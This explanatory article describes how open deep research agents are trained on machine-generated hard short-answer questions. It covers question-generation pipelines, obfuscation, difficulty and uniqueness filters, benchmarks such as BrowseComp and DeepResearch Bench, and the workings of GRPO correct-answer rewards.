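# Training deep research agents on generated short-answer questions

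## Deep research agents and two ways to reward them

A deep research agent is a language model that searches and reads the web over many steps and then writes an answer or a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer commercial versions, and universities and companies have released open ones since 2025. The commercial products are best known for their reports, which are long, structured, cited answers to open-ended requests. But *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) points out that developers have trained most of the open agents on the narrower task of short-answer questions. The answer to such a question is one name, date or number, which a program can compare with a stored answer. These questions can be very hard, and language models can generate them in bulk. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that gets better at them also gets better at writing reports.

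### What an agent does with a request

Suppose a homeowner asks whether to replace the gas boiler in a 1930s house with a heat pump. A useful reply runs to several pages, covers purchase price, running costs at local tariffs, insulation, noise and grants, and links to its sources. Two competent advisers would write quite different reports, and both could be good.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) gives an example question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The question asks for the title of a short-lived 1990s television series and supplies three facts about the cast: one actor was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

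The agent works through both requests in the same loop. It reasons about what it needs to know, calls a tool, reads what the tool returns, and reasons again. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses three tools, which send a query to a search engine, open a web page, and find a keyword on the open page. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the returned text and the final answer. For the television question, a trajectory might include dozens of searches through cast lists and actors' biographies, most of them unsuccessful.

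The agent can stop looking for the series once it finds one that fits all the clues, but it has no such test for whether the homeowner's report is finished. It has to decide what to include, and what to do when an installer's website and a consumer group disagree about running costs. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), treats finding an answer and writing a report as successive stages. Systems at the agentic search stage find the right sources and extract an answer with little synthesis. Systems at the next stage, integrated research, combine varied evidence into a structured report and handle conflicts and uncertainty.

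### Imitation and reward

Developers usually train an agent in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example trajectories, often produced by a stronger model. A stored answer is already useful at this step because developers can use it to filter the examples. Shao and colleagues had GPT-5 generate trajectories for short questions and long-form requests. They discarded short-question trajectories that ended in a wrong answer, but for long-form requests they could only check that a trajectory followed the expected format.

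The next step is reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. (GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several attempts at the same question.) What the model learns at this step depends on what the score measures.

The score for a short-answer question can be 1 if the final answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. The research literature calls this an outcome reward; "correct-answer reward" is a plainer name. Developers can check for a match by comparing text strings, but this rejects correct answers with unexpected spellings. Many therefore use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Shi and colleagues note that rules such as exact matching work well for short, well-defined answers but poorly for open-ended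 questions.

A report needs a different kind of score, usually based on a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge model checks the text against. The criteria for the heat pump report might include whether it gives running costs at current tariffs, whether it says that old radiators may need replacing, and whether the linked pages support its figures. The reward then depends on how many criteria the report meets. Both kinds of training use judge models, but judging a report is much harder. A judge needs some knowledge of insulation to decide whether a report has covered it adequately, but almost no judgment to decide whether two titles name the same series.

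### Why a stored answer makes checking cheap

The best-known argument for training on checkable tasks is in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by Jason Wei, the first author of the BrowseComp paper. Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to verify. Solving a BrowseComp question may likewise mean browsing hundreds of websites, while checking a proposed answer only means looking up whether it meets the conditions. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, where the checker has to repeat the addition. Some tasks are harder to check than to do, and Wei's example is an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write.

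A research report is an essay of this sort. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of report-writing tasks, found that reports by Google's agent contained on average 111 distinct statements that the cited page supported. A checker has to compare well over a hundred statements with their sources to verify one such report, and will still not know what the report left out.

Wei adds that people can improve the asymmetry by doing some of the research beforehand. Anyone with an answer key can grade a competition mathematics problem, and a computer with good test cases can grade a program without reading the code. The stored answer to a short-answer question is also an answer key. The question writer does the research once, and the answer can then be used to grade every attempt by any model. Preparation helps less when many answers would be acceptable. Wei gives the example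 of naming a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous players helps somewhat but may omit a correct answer. A rubric for a report has the same weakness, since a good report can contain something valuable that nobody thought to list.

From these observations Wei derives a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make a task verifiable:

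- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can be checked at once;
- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- the score can rank solutions by degree, beyond passing or failing them.

Short-answer questions clearly have the first three. The fourth is less certain, because a correct title does not show whether the agent checked all three actors or guessed after checking one. They lack the last, though Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results produces a graded score.

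Reports are hard to score consistently. Du and colleagues had four agents write reports on 50 tasks and three experts score each report. When the experts compared two reports on the same task, they agreed about 68% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Their scores on 13 tasks were so inconsistent that the researchers left those tasks out of part of the analysis. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to expect such disagreement. Reports succeed or fail in several ways at once, including factual support, coverage and the handling of contradictions, and which of these matter depends on the request, so a single reliable check seldom exists.

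The cost of grading is a smaller obstacle. Du and colleagues' preferred judge model cost about 13 cents per task, so grading 50,000 training attempts would cost about $6,500. A judge that cost 4 cents per task agreed with the experts almost as often. The harder problem is that reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever the judge rewards, and even experts often disagree about what a judge should reward in a report.

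### The two benchmarks

Evaluation is divided the same way. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) sorts earlier work into short-form question answering, with benchmarks such as BrowseComp, and long-form report generation, with benchmarks such as DeepResearch Bench. Most of the evidence on whether short-answer training helps report writing involves one or both of these benchmarks.

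BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to politics and geography. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a human annotator wrote each question by starting from a known fact and adding conditions until only that fact satisfied them all. The annotator then confirmed that up to five simple searches did not turn up the answer and that leading models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent, failed the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the annotator made the question harder. In *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean counterpart that follows the original method, a model extracts the final answer from each response and checks it against the stored answer. The score is the percentage correct.

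Progress on BrowseComp has been fast. In 2025, Allabadi and colleagues tested an open agent and two commercial systems on 60 of its questions, and all three scored zero. The best system in the original BrowseComp paper got about half right, using a lot of computation per question. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues cited scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model. Leakage may explain some of that rise, since *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that the questions and answers have been spreading onto the web through papers, leaderboards and logs. The same two models scored 45.7% and 30.0% on the new Korean questions, but Lee and colleagues allowed only ten searches per question, so the drop does not show how much leakage raised the BrowseComp scores.

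DeepResearch Bench is much smaller, with 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. To make its subjects reflect real demand, Du and colleagues took 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search, used a language model to pick out the 44,019 that called for deep research, and sorted these into 22 fields. The number of tasks per field follows the distribution of these queries. Senior practitioners and people with doctorates, all with more than five years' experience in their field, then proposed the tasks, which Du and colleagues screened by hand.

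To grade a report, a judge model first sets task-specific weights for four dimensions (comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability) and writes criteria for each. It then marks the agent's report and a reference report side by side. The score is T / (T + R), where T is the agent's weighted mark and R is the reference's, and papers usually multiply it by 100. A report as good as the reference therefore scores 50, and one with a mark of 6 against the reference's 8 scores about 43. The systems in the original paper all scored between 28 and 49, so a gap of three or four points is a sizeable part of the range.

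The reference reports used for this score came from Google's deep research agent, which also came top, and the judge was a Google model. However, the judge's preferences between reports matched the experts' 71% of the time, slightly more often than the experts matched one another. The researchers remove the citations before the judge reads a report, and a separate procedure checks whether the cited pages support the statements attached to them. A paper that gives only the quality score therefore doesn't show how accurate the citations are. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which builds on the benchmark, argues that a final report is an inadequate guide to the searching and reasoning behind it. The same objection could apply to BrowseComp, which grades only the final answer.

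### The proxy claim and its denial

Zhang and colleagues make the most direct case for short-answer training. In the limitations section of their January 2026 paper, they call synthetic short-form question answering "an effective proxy for open-ended deep research tasks" because both require the ability to seek information over many steps. On this view, searching is the skill that is hard to learn, and an agent that learns it from questions about television casts can use it to research heat pumps.

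Other developers make a similar assumption with less emphasis. In *Open Data Synthesis for Deep Research*, the paper behind the InfoSeek dataset, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) set report writing aside and use only questions with a unique, verifiable answer. They chose these questions for verifiability and reproducibility, which are reasons of convenience, but they also call complex question answering "a representative instance of deep research". In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest how the skill might carry over to reports. They propose that their agent, trained only on short-answer questions, learned to break a problem into parts and explore several hypotheses at once, which writing a report also requires. They add that their setup demands a full explanation with citations even when the answer is one name.

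Shao and colleagues take the opposite position in *DR Tulu*, which first appeared in November 2025. They open by saying that reinforcement learning on easily verifiable short questions "does not extend to realistic long-form tasks". In a follow-up, *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, write that questions about entities with short answers do not readily extend to research tasks in other domains.

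These statements conflict less than they seem to, because "does not extend" has two meanings. It may mean that the training method cannot be applied to reports, since a report has no stored answer to match. That is true almost by definition, and Zhang and colleagues could accept it. They concede that their own method may not adapt directly to open-ended requests, which leave some requirements unstated. It may also mean that the skills an agent learns from short questions do not improve its reports. Only this second meaning contradicts the proxy claim, and an experiment can test it.

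"Effective" is also ambiguous. It could mean that short-answer training raises an agent's report scores at all, or that it raises them as much as the same effort spent training on reports would. A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how the two kinds of training compare. An agent could gain several points on DeepResearch Bench from short questions alone and still score lower than one trained on reports, and each side could cite that result in its favor.

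## How the hard short-answer questions are generated

Writing questions by hand, as was done for BrowseComp, would be too slow and expensive for a training set. Older collections are large enough but too easy. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset based on Wikipedia, has more than 100,000 questions, but *ORBIT* (Thakur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each takes only about two steps to answer. Developers of deep research agents therefore use language models to write harder questions in bulk.

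Nearly all programs that generate these questions work backward from the answer, as the BrowseComp annotators did. A program chooses an answer, collects facts that lead away from it, and writes a question that mentions the distant facts and hides the names in between. It then makes the wording vaguer, checks that only one answer fits, and throws out questions that are too easy. An agent starts with only the clues and has to find the route to the answer that the program already knows. *Glasseek* (2026) points out that this means keeping track of several candidates and testing each one against clues from other parts of the question.

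### From a plain fact to an obfuscated question

Here is a fictional example. A program picks the bridge engineer Ilse Brandvold as its answer. The plainest question is "Who designed the Hallin Bridge?", which one search would settle. The program collects three more facts about Brandvold and could add them all to the question, but this would not make it any harder while the bridge's name is still there. So it replaces the names and dates with vaguer descriptions, a step known as obfuscation. The question becomes:

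*Which engineer, born in the 1890s, studied in a German city on the Elbe, designed a bridge that replaced a ferry between the world wars, and had a sibling who competed at the Olympics?*

Suppose that the web has information on 3,000 bridge engineers. The candidates then narrow as follows.

| Original fact | Clue in the question | Engineers who fit this clue | Engineers who fit this and all earlier clues |
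|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1894 | Born in the 1890s | 500 | 500 |
| Studied in Dresden | Studied in a German city on the Elbe | 120 | 22 |
| Designed the Hallin Bridge | Designed a bridge that replaced a ferry between the wars | 300 | 4 |
| Brother won a rowing medal in 1920 | Had a sibling who competed at the Olympics | 40 | 1 |

Each clue alone fits at least 40 engineers, but only Brandvold fits all four. Every clue is necessary. Without the one about the Elbe, for instance, a second engineer would also fit.

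Small changes in wording can make the question too easy or ambiguous. If the last clue still mentioned a rowing medal in 1920, it might fit only one engineer in the world. An agent could search for that year's medalists, find Brandvold's brother, and ignore the other three clues. If "a German city on the Elbe" became "abroad", and the second engineer had also studied abroad, the question would have two correct answers. The program would have stored only one of them, so an agent that named the other engineer would score zero.

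### Where the facts come from

The main designs differ most in how they collect facts. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses two existing knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the relations between them. The graphs are KILT, which is based on Wikipedia, and AMiner, which covers academic research. The program takes a partly random walk of five to nine steps between entities, with a language model picking the most relevant candidate at each step. The walk only visits entities with four to eight outgoing links, because highly connected entities tend to be famous and easy to guess, while poorly connected ones leave few ways to continue. An attribute of the last entity becomes the answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then makes the details along the path vaguer and writes the question.

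A walk like this produces a chain of facts. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, argue that chains are too orderly to teach an agent how to explore. They sort questions into three levels of uncertainty:

- At level 1, the model knows the answer or can find it with one simple search.
- At level 2, the question may need many steps, but each step makes the next one clear.
- At level 3, several unknown entities constrain one another, and nothing in the question shows where to start.

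To produce level 3 questions, the program starts from an obscure entity in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and reads about it on the web. It extracts related entities, then builds a dense network by repeatedly picking an entity already in the network and looking for new ones to attach to it. The program samples small connected pieces of this network, called subgraphs, and writes a question from each. One published example asks for a scientific chronology that ends in the year an early Christian poet died. OpenAI's o3 model needed up to 40 tool calls to solve some of these questions.

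Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in a follow-up, *WebSailor-V2*, that growing a graph outward from a seed mostly produces trees, whose branches never meet. They add links between existing entities so that the paths form loops. The denser graph has too many subgraphs to list, so they sample them with random walks.

Xia and colleagues deliberately build trees for InfoSeek, with the answer at the root. One language model, the planner, decides where the tree should grow, and another, the browser, reads web pages to find the facts. The planner can add breadth by attaching several claims that together identify an entity, or depth by following a hyperlink to a new entity. In the example above, the clue about Brandvold's sibling adds breadth. To add depth, the program could add a clue that the bridge stands in a certain chemist's hometown, along with further clues that identify the chemist. Each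 link in such a chain is called a hop.

Xia and colleagues define the answer as the one entity left in the intersection

S(c₁) ∩ … ∩ S(cₖ) ∩ H(y₁) ∩ … ∩ H(yₘ),

where S(c) is the set of entities that satisfy clue c, and H(y) is the set that remains after solving sub-question y. Each sub-question can have clues and sub-questions of its own. A question with clues but no sub-questions is a plain list of constraints like the Brandvold question, and a single line of sub-questions is an ordinary multi-hop chain. The dataset has 52,138 questions and cost $571.80 to make, or about 1.1 cents per question.

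Other developers don't build an explicit graph. *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) gives a language model a starting entity from Wikipedia and three BrowseComp questions as examples. The model searches and browses until it decides it has enough material for a question. In one case it started from Brazil's national football team and reached the final of the 1976 FA Cup, an English football competition. The answer to the resulting question was the minute of the winning goal.

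Thakur and colleagues wanted to avoid paid services altogether. For ORBIT, they collected Wikipedia page titles in 15 subject areas and wrote a script that entered prompts into DeepSeek's chat website, where the model searched the web and wrote a question inspired by each title. This method was slow, taking two to three months to produce 44,100 question-answer pairs, of which about 20,000 passed later checks.

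| Dataset | Developers | Source of facts | Size | Main control on quality or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive | Lu and colleagues | Random walks over knowledge graphs | 3,250 pairs | GPT-4o with search must fail four times |
| WebSailor | Li and colleagues | Subgraphs of a network built from the web | Just over 2,000 example trajectories for fine-tuning | Trajectories must end in the correct answer and use more than five tool calls |
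| InfoSeek | Xia and colleagues | Trees built from Wikipedia and web pages | 52,138 pairs | One model must fail from memory, and another must find a single answer in the source pages |
| WebExplorer | Liu and colleagues | Free exploration by a model | About 40,000 pairs | Five rounds of rewriting |
| ORBIT | Thakur and colleagues | Searches by a model, starting from Wikipedia titles | About 20,000 pairs | Three models check the answer |

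Generated questions may be better for training than the benchmark questions they imitate. WebSailor-V2 reports that training a model directly on BrowseComp's test questions gave substantially worse results than training on its own synthetic data, though it gives no figures. It suggests that the human-written questions are too few and too varied for a model to learn a consistent pattern.

### How obfuscation works

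*Glasseek* describes obfuscation as a many-to-one mapping. The program replaces an entity with a broader concept that also covers other entities, so an agent that reads the concept cannot tell which entity the program had in mind. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, list five ways to do this:

- a category can replace a name, so that the International Monetary Fund becomes "an international financial institution";
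- a range can replace a number, so that 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century";
- a remark about form can replace a word, so that Hannah becomes someone whose given name is a palindrome;
- arithmetic can disguise a number, so that 42 becomes a multiple of six;
- an exclusion can replace a name, so that Canada becomes a North American country that does not border Mexico.

All five leave the agent with little to type into a search engine. They also make the questions unlike ordinary requests. Someone who wants a report on heat pumps will normally say "heat pump", so an agent that learns to work out what a disguised description refers to is practicing a skill it seldom needs for report requests.

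Liu and colleagues obfuscate their questions in stages. The first version of the football question included the name Manchester United, a record attendance at a World Cup match, and the scorer's age at death, 44. Over five rounds, a model removed the most revealing clues and made the rest vaguer. It replaced "Manchester United" with "a First Division giant" and removed the age at death. Across the dataset, this rewriting reduced Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 86.6% to 67.1% and raised the average number of tool-use turns from 7.9 to 9.9. The questions were still far easier than those in BrowseComp, on which the same model scored 12.2%.

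### Discarding questions that are too easy

The simplest filter gives each question to a model and discards the ones it answers correctly. Lu and colleagues let GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, try each question four times with basic search tools, and kept the question only if all four attempts failed. Xia and colleagues tested for memorized answers by giving their questions to a model without search, and removed the 2% it answered correctly.

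A model's failure to answer a question from memory is weak evidence that the question is hard to research. A larger model without search got about 92% of the InfoSeek questions wrong, which Xia and colleagues took as a sign of difficulty. But Qwen3.5-397B, a 2026 open model, solved 97.5% of a sample of 200 when Deng and colleagues gave it search tools. It also solved 94% of a DeepDive sample, although GPT-4o had failed every DeepDive question four times. A difficulty filter is limited by the model it uses, so datasets from 2025 may now be too easy to train strong agents.

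A filter that keeps only the questions a model fails also selects for flawed questions, because models fail on questions with wrong or ambiguous answers too. Deng and colleagues found evidence of this when human annotators checked samples of 50 questions. Of the questions that a strong agent solved in their original form, 94% had a unique answer. Of those the agent could solve only after a repair, 72% had a unique answer in their original form.

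Low accuracy on generated questions is hard to interpret, because the questions may be hard, some stored answers may be wrong, or both. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 4 Sonnet got only 35% of WebSailor's questions right, less than on any other training set they compared. One of the two sample questions in the WebSailor paper asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, but the printed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris, which looks like an error.

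Newer pipelines therefore also require some successful attempts. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of open models, describes questions in five difficulty bands, ranging from two hops with no obfuscated entities to six hops with four. A strong model answering from memory must fail each question eight times, which shows that search is necessary. An agent with search must then succeed at least once in eight attempts, which shows that the stored answer can be found. Its success rate over the first four attempts must also stay below a limit set for the band. Writing about science tasks, the K2 Team warns that the answer checker may be at fault when no agent can solve a task.

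### Questions with more than one answer

A generated question may have a valid answer other than the stored one. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Marco DeepResearch*, call this a common bottleneck in existing methods and warn that training on such questions becomes biased and unstable. They attribute the problem to obfuscation. Vaguer clues each fit more entities, so a second entity is more likely to fit them all. An agent that finds this second answer can then be penalized for good research. An unanswerable question probably does less harm in reinforcement learning, because if every attempt scores zero, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce.

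Zhu and colleagues assign models to three roles to find rival answers. A generator writes two or three vague constraints that describe the answer. An attacker then searches for a different entity that satisfies all of them. If it finds one, an analyzer adds a constraint that excludes the rival, and the attacker tries again, for up to ten rounds. In the Brandvold example, the attacker might find the second engineer who had studied abroad, and the analyzer could then bring back the clue about the Elbe.

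Each new constraint excludes at least one rival answer, but the process stops when the attacker finds no more rivals, and the attacker may have missed some. The researchers reviewed 100 finished samples by hand and found a clear mismatch between question and answer in fewer than ten. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, training could still reward the wrong answer on up to a tenth of the questions.

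Other checks mainly test whether the stored answer fits the question. Thakur and colleagues had DeepSeek's model verify its own answers against every part of the question, which left 27,100 of the 44,100 pairs. Two other models then tried to answer the questions from the web pages that DeepSeek's model had cited. This can expose a wrong answer, but pages chosen to support one answer are unlikely to mention another that also fits. In a similar check by Xia and colleagues, a model is given the source pages mixed with irrelevant ones. They drop the question if the model finds no answer, a wrong answer or several possible answers.

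*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adopts the method of *Glasseek* and designs each question from the start to have only one answer. Its example is a question about the release year of a film with three actors, who are identified only by their other roles. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, and the only film with all three is *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012). Any two of them have also appeared together in a film from another year, such as Hardy and Caine in *Inception* (2010).

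The program turns this into a rule for choosing clues. It selects three or four entities connected to the answer and lists the candidates that fit each one. Only one candidate may appear in all the lists, which prevents ambiguity. Any two lists must share at least two candidates with different answers, so two clues are never enough to identify the answer. This is stricter than the rule in InfoSeek, where no clue's list of candidates may contain another's. InfoSeek's rule excludes a clue that identifies the answer alone, but two clues could still be enough together. Under the Bathys rule, a question with four clues may still need only three of them.

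Obfuscation can upset the balance again, so two agents with web access check the final wording. One attempts the question repeatedly to estimate how often it can be solved. The other tries to solve it and looks for competing answers before seeing the stored one. If a question fails, the program weakens clues that reveal too much or restores facts the question needs, then repeats the checks. It discards questions that still fail after a set number of repairs. The answer is guaranteed to be unique only among the candidates the program has examined, because nobody can list every film or engineer on the web.

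### Shortcuts and memorized answers

A question can have a unique answer and a long chain of supporting facts but still be easy to solve. Deng and colleagues argue that its difficulty depends on the cheapest route to the answer, which may be much shorter than the route the program intended. They call a set of clues identifying if only the stored answer satisfies all of them. An agent needs evidence for just one identifying set. For an agent that never guesses or relies on memory, the number of searches and page visits is at least

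min over identifying sets P of max(M(P), D(P)).

M(P) is the number of retrievals needed to find evidence for every clue in P. D(P) is the length of the longest chain of retrievals in which each depends on a name or fact from the one before. If a single search confirms one identifying set, the minimum number of retrievals is one, no matter how many facts the program used.

Deng and colleagues describe four kinds of shortcut, with a real case of each:

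- One page may support several clues. A question about a Pacific holding company had clues about its history and its founder's hotel career, but the first search returned a snippet that named the company and described its business.
- One clue may be too specific. Four clues pointed to the year 1951, and the agent found it by searching only for the first regular color broadcasts on American television.
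- The question may contain a searchable phrase. One quoted a union leader as saying that people "want to work, not protest", and a search for those words led to the leader's name.
- The model may already know the answer. Given clues about a Roman conqueror, a naval battle and a legendary queen, it proposed Cleopatra before searching at all.

The sample question in the ORBIT paper has a similar weakness. It asks for the running time of a 2017 animated film set inside a smartphone's messaging app and adds clues about the director, the cast and the studio. The year and the setting are enough to identify *The Emoji Movie*, so the agent can skip the other clues and look up the running time.

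Developers guard against memorized or leaked answers in several ways. *K2-Horizon* automatically rejects a rewritten description if it still contains the hidden name. Zhu and colleagues also check for leaked names, and they remove questions that leading models can answer without search. Deng and colleagues prefer obscure answers, especially those without an English Wikipedia page.

To block the other shortcuts, Deng and colleagues' program, FORT, takes its clues from different sources and favors facts that many entities share. For Marie Curie, it would choose "worked at a university in France" over her Nobel Prizes in two fields. It also derives facts that probably do not appear on any single page, such as the age difference between a scientist and their advisor. A search agent then tries to answer each draft question. If the agent succeeds in fewer than 30 retrievals, FORT revises the question.

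One such draft asked for the director of a film whose running time had digits adding up to 10. Another clue was that, in the year of the film's release, the Soviet Union shot down an aircraft that had left from an airport with four runways. These details revealed the year and left few possible films. The revised question specifies only that the digits add up to a multiple of five, that "a certain country" shot the aircraft down during the Cold War, and that the flight left from an international airport. Among drafts with shortcuts, revision raised the average number of retrievals from 28.7 to 55.6. In a sample of 50, however, it lowered the share with a unique answer from 96% to 92% and the share with unambiguous wording from 98% to 92%.

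Deng and colleagues then compared their questions with those in earlier datasets, including two other 2026 training sets, OpenSeeker and REDSearcher. Qwen3.5-397B attempted 200 questions from each. The last three columns cover only its successful attempts.

| Dataset | Solved | Average round in which the answer first appeared | Average retrievals | Model named the answer before finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
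| InfoSeek | 97.5% | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% |
| DeepDive | 94.0% | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% |
| OpenSeeker | 67.5% | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% |
| REDSearcher | 59.5% | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| FORT | 60.5% | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% |

The number of retrievals can be misleading. The model made about 85 retrievals per OpenSeeker question, but on average the answer had appeared by the ninth round, and in almost a third of cases the model had named it before it appeared on any page. The model spent much of the remaining effort on checking or detours. FORT and REDSearcher questions were about equally likely to be solved, but the answer to a FORT question took far longer to appear. That result is partly by design, since the FORT program uses the same kinds of measurement to revise its drafts.

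Training offers a more independent test. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on four sets of 3,000 trajectories. Three sets came from six earlier datasets and averaged 30, 65 and 100 retrievals per question. The resulting models scored 55.7%, 59.7% and 60.7% on BrowseComp. The fourth set came from FORT questions and also averaged 100 retrievals, and the model trained on it scored 63.9%. Training on longer searches therefore raised scores, and at the same search length the FORT questions added another 3.2 points. That difference is only modest evidence, because each model was tested once and chance can easily move such a score by a point or two.

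The difference was larger in a second experiment. Deng and colleagues removed FORT's six main protections against shortcuts, including obfuscation and the preference for obscure answers. The agent that tested the questions then solved 92.0% of them, up from 64.2%, and needed a third as many retrievals. A small model trained on the weakened questions scored 54.9% on BrowseComp, compared with 61.9% when trained on the fully protected ones.

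## How a correct-answer reward trains persistent searching

Developers use the stored answer in supervised fine-tuning only to decide which example trajectories the model should copy, but in reinforcement learning they use it to grade every attempt the model makes. The grade gives no credit for the number of searches or the quality of the sources, yet agents trained with it often search for longer.

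### One training step

Take the fictional question about the bridge engineer Ilse Brandvold. A GRPO training step on this question has four stages:

1. The current model attempts the question several times. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts soon diverge. Liu and colleagues sample 8 attempts per question for WebExplorer, and Lu and colleagues sample 16 for DeepDive.
2. A program compares each final answer with "Ilse Brandvold" and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.
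3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt was above or below the group's average.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. Everything the model wrote in one attempt, from the first query to the final answer, gets the same advantage.

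The standard formula for the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts give the correct answer, Brandvold. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

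| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. If all eight attempts have the same result, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

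### Matching the answer

An exact string comparison in the second stage can reject correct answers that are worded differently from the stored one. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025), which describes an open agent from Alibaba, includes a training question with the stored answer "12th Cavalry Regiment". An agent might reasonably write "the 12th Cavalry" or "Twelfth Cavalry Regiment", and an exact comparison would reject both.

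Under GRPO, wrongly rejecting a correct answer discourages the search that found it. Suppose two of eight attempts find the right regiment, but one words the name differently and fails the string comparison. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six attempts that did not find the regiment.

Lu and colleagues use a judge model because an entity can have several valid names. Liu and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, an open model, as the judge. A judge model can handle differences in abbreviation, spelling and translation, but it cannot make up for a poor stored answer. Another printed Tongyi question asks for the percentage by which a chemical bond lengthens and for the orbital interaction that weakens most. The stored answer gives only the interaction, so the judge cannot check the percentage.

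### Keeping questions at the right difficulty

Questions that are far too hard or far too easy waste most of the attempts made on them. If the model has a probability p of solving a question, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This probability is about 99% when p is 50%, but only 34% when p is 5% or 95%, and 8% when p is 1%. When p is 5%, sampling 16 attempts raises it to 56% but takes twice the compute.

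Before training, QwQ-32B, the model behind the larger version of DeepDive, answered only 1.9% of a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions correctly, even with search tools. It averaged only 1.5 turns per question, where a turn is one round of reasoning and tool use. Reinforcement learning would have had few correct answers to reward, which is one reason to start with imitation. The same problem supports a decision by Liu and colleagues, who saw no need to make their training questions as hard as BrowseComp's because most open models at the time scored below 20% on that benchmark.

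Questions also become easier as the model improves, so a fixed set gradually stops being useful. The Tongyi team first had its fine-tuned model attempt every question several times, and removed the questions the model always or never solved. During reinforcement learning, a separate process used newer versions of the model to search the full collection for questions that had become moderately difficult. When the reward stopped rising, or after a set number of steps, the team swapped these in for questions the model had mastered. The team credits these replacements for the steady rise in reward throughout training.

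Developers sometimes add smaller terms to the reward, and these can produce a signal even when every attempt fails. Liu and colleagues add up to 0.2 for correctly formatted reasoning and tool calls. The Tongyi team uses a pure 0-or-1 reward because fine-tuning has already taught its model the format. Lu and colleagues require correct formatting for any reward at all, and they subtract a penalty for repetitive searching:

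reward = correctness − 0.1 × S,

where S is the average similarity between pairs of queries in the attempt. The similarity of two queries is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both. "Bridge engineer Dresden" and "bridge engineer Elbe" share two words out of four, so their similarity is 0.5.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so a penalty much smaller than the reward of 1 can still have a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and S is 0.2 in four of them and 0.4 in the rest. The rewards are −0.02 and −0.04. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation of 0.01 gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if half the attempts had been correct. Even on a question the model cannot solve, this training would therefore push the model strongly toward more varied queries. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the penalty reduced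 the number of tool calls by about 14% and improved accuracy late in training.

### Why searches get longer

Suppose six of the eight attempts at the Brandvold question stop after about 12 searches and settle on an engineer who fits three of the four clues. The other two reject that engineer, try new queries, and reach Brandvold after about 25 searches. Only these two get a positive advantage. The update makes the model more likely to do what they did, which includes rejecting a near match and searching again after a failure. If the same thing happens on many questions, the average number of searches per attempt increases, although the reward does not depend on that number.

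An easy question doesn't train an agent to keep searching, because an attempt that stops after three searches is as likely to be right as one that continues. Developers therefore work hard to remove shortcuts.

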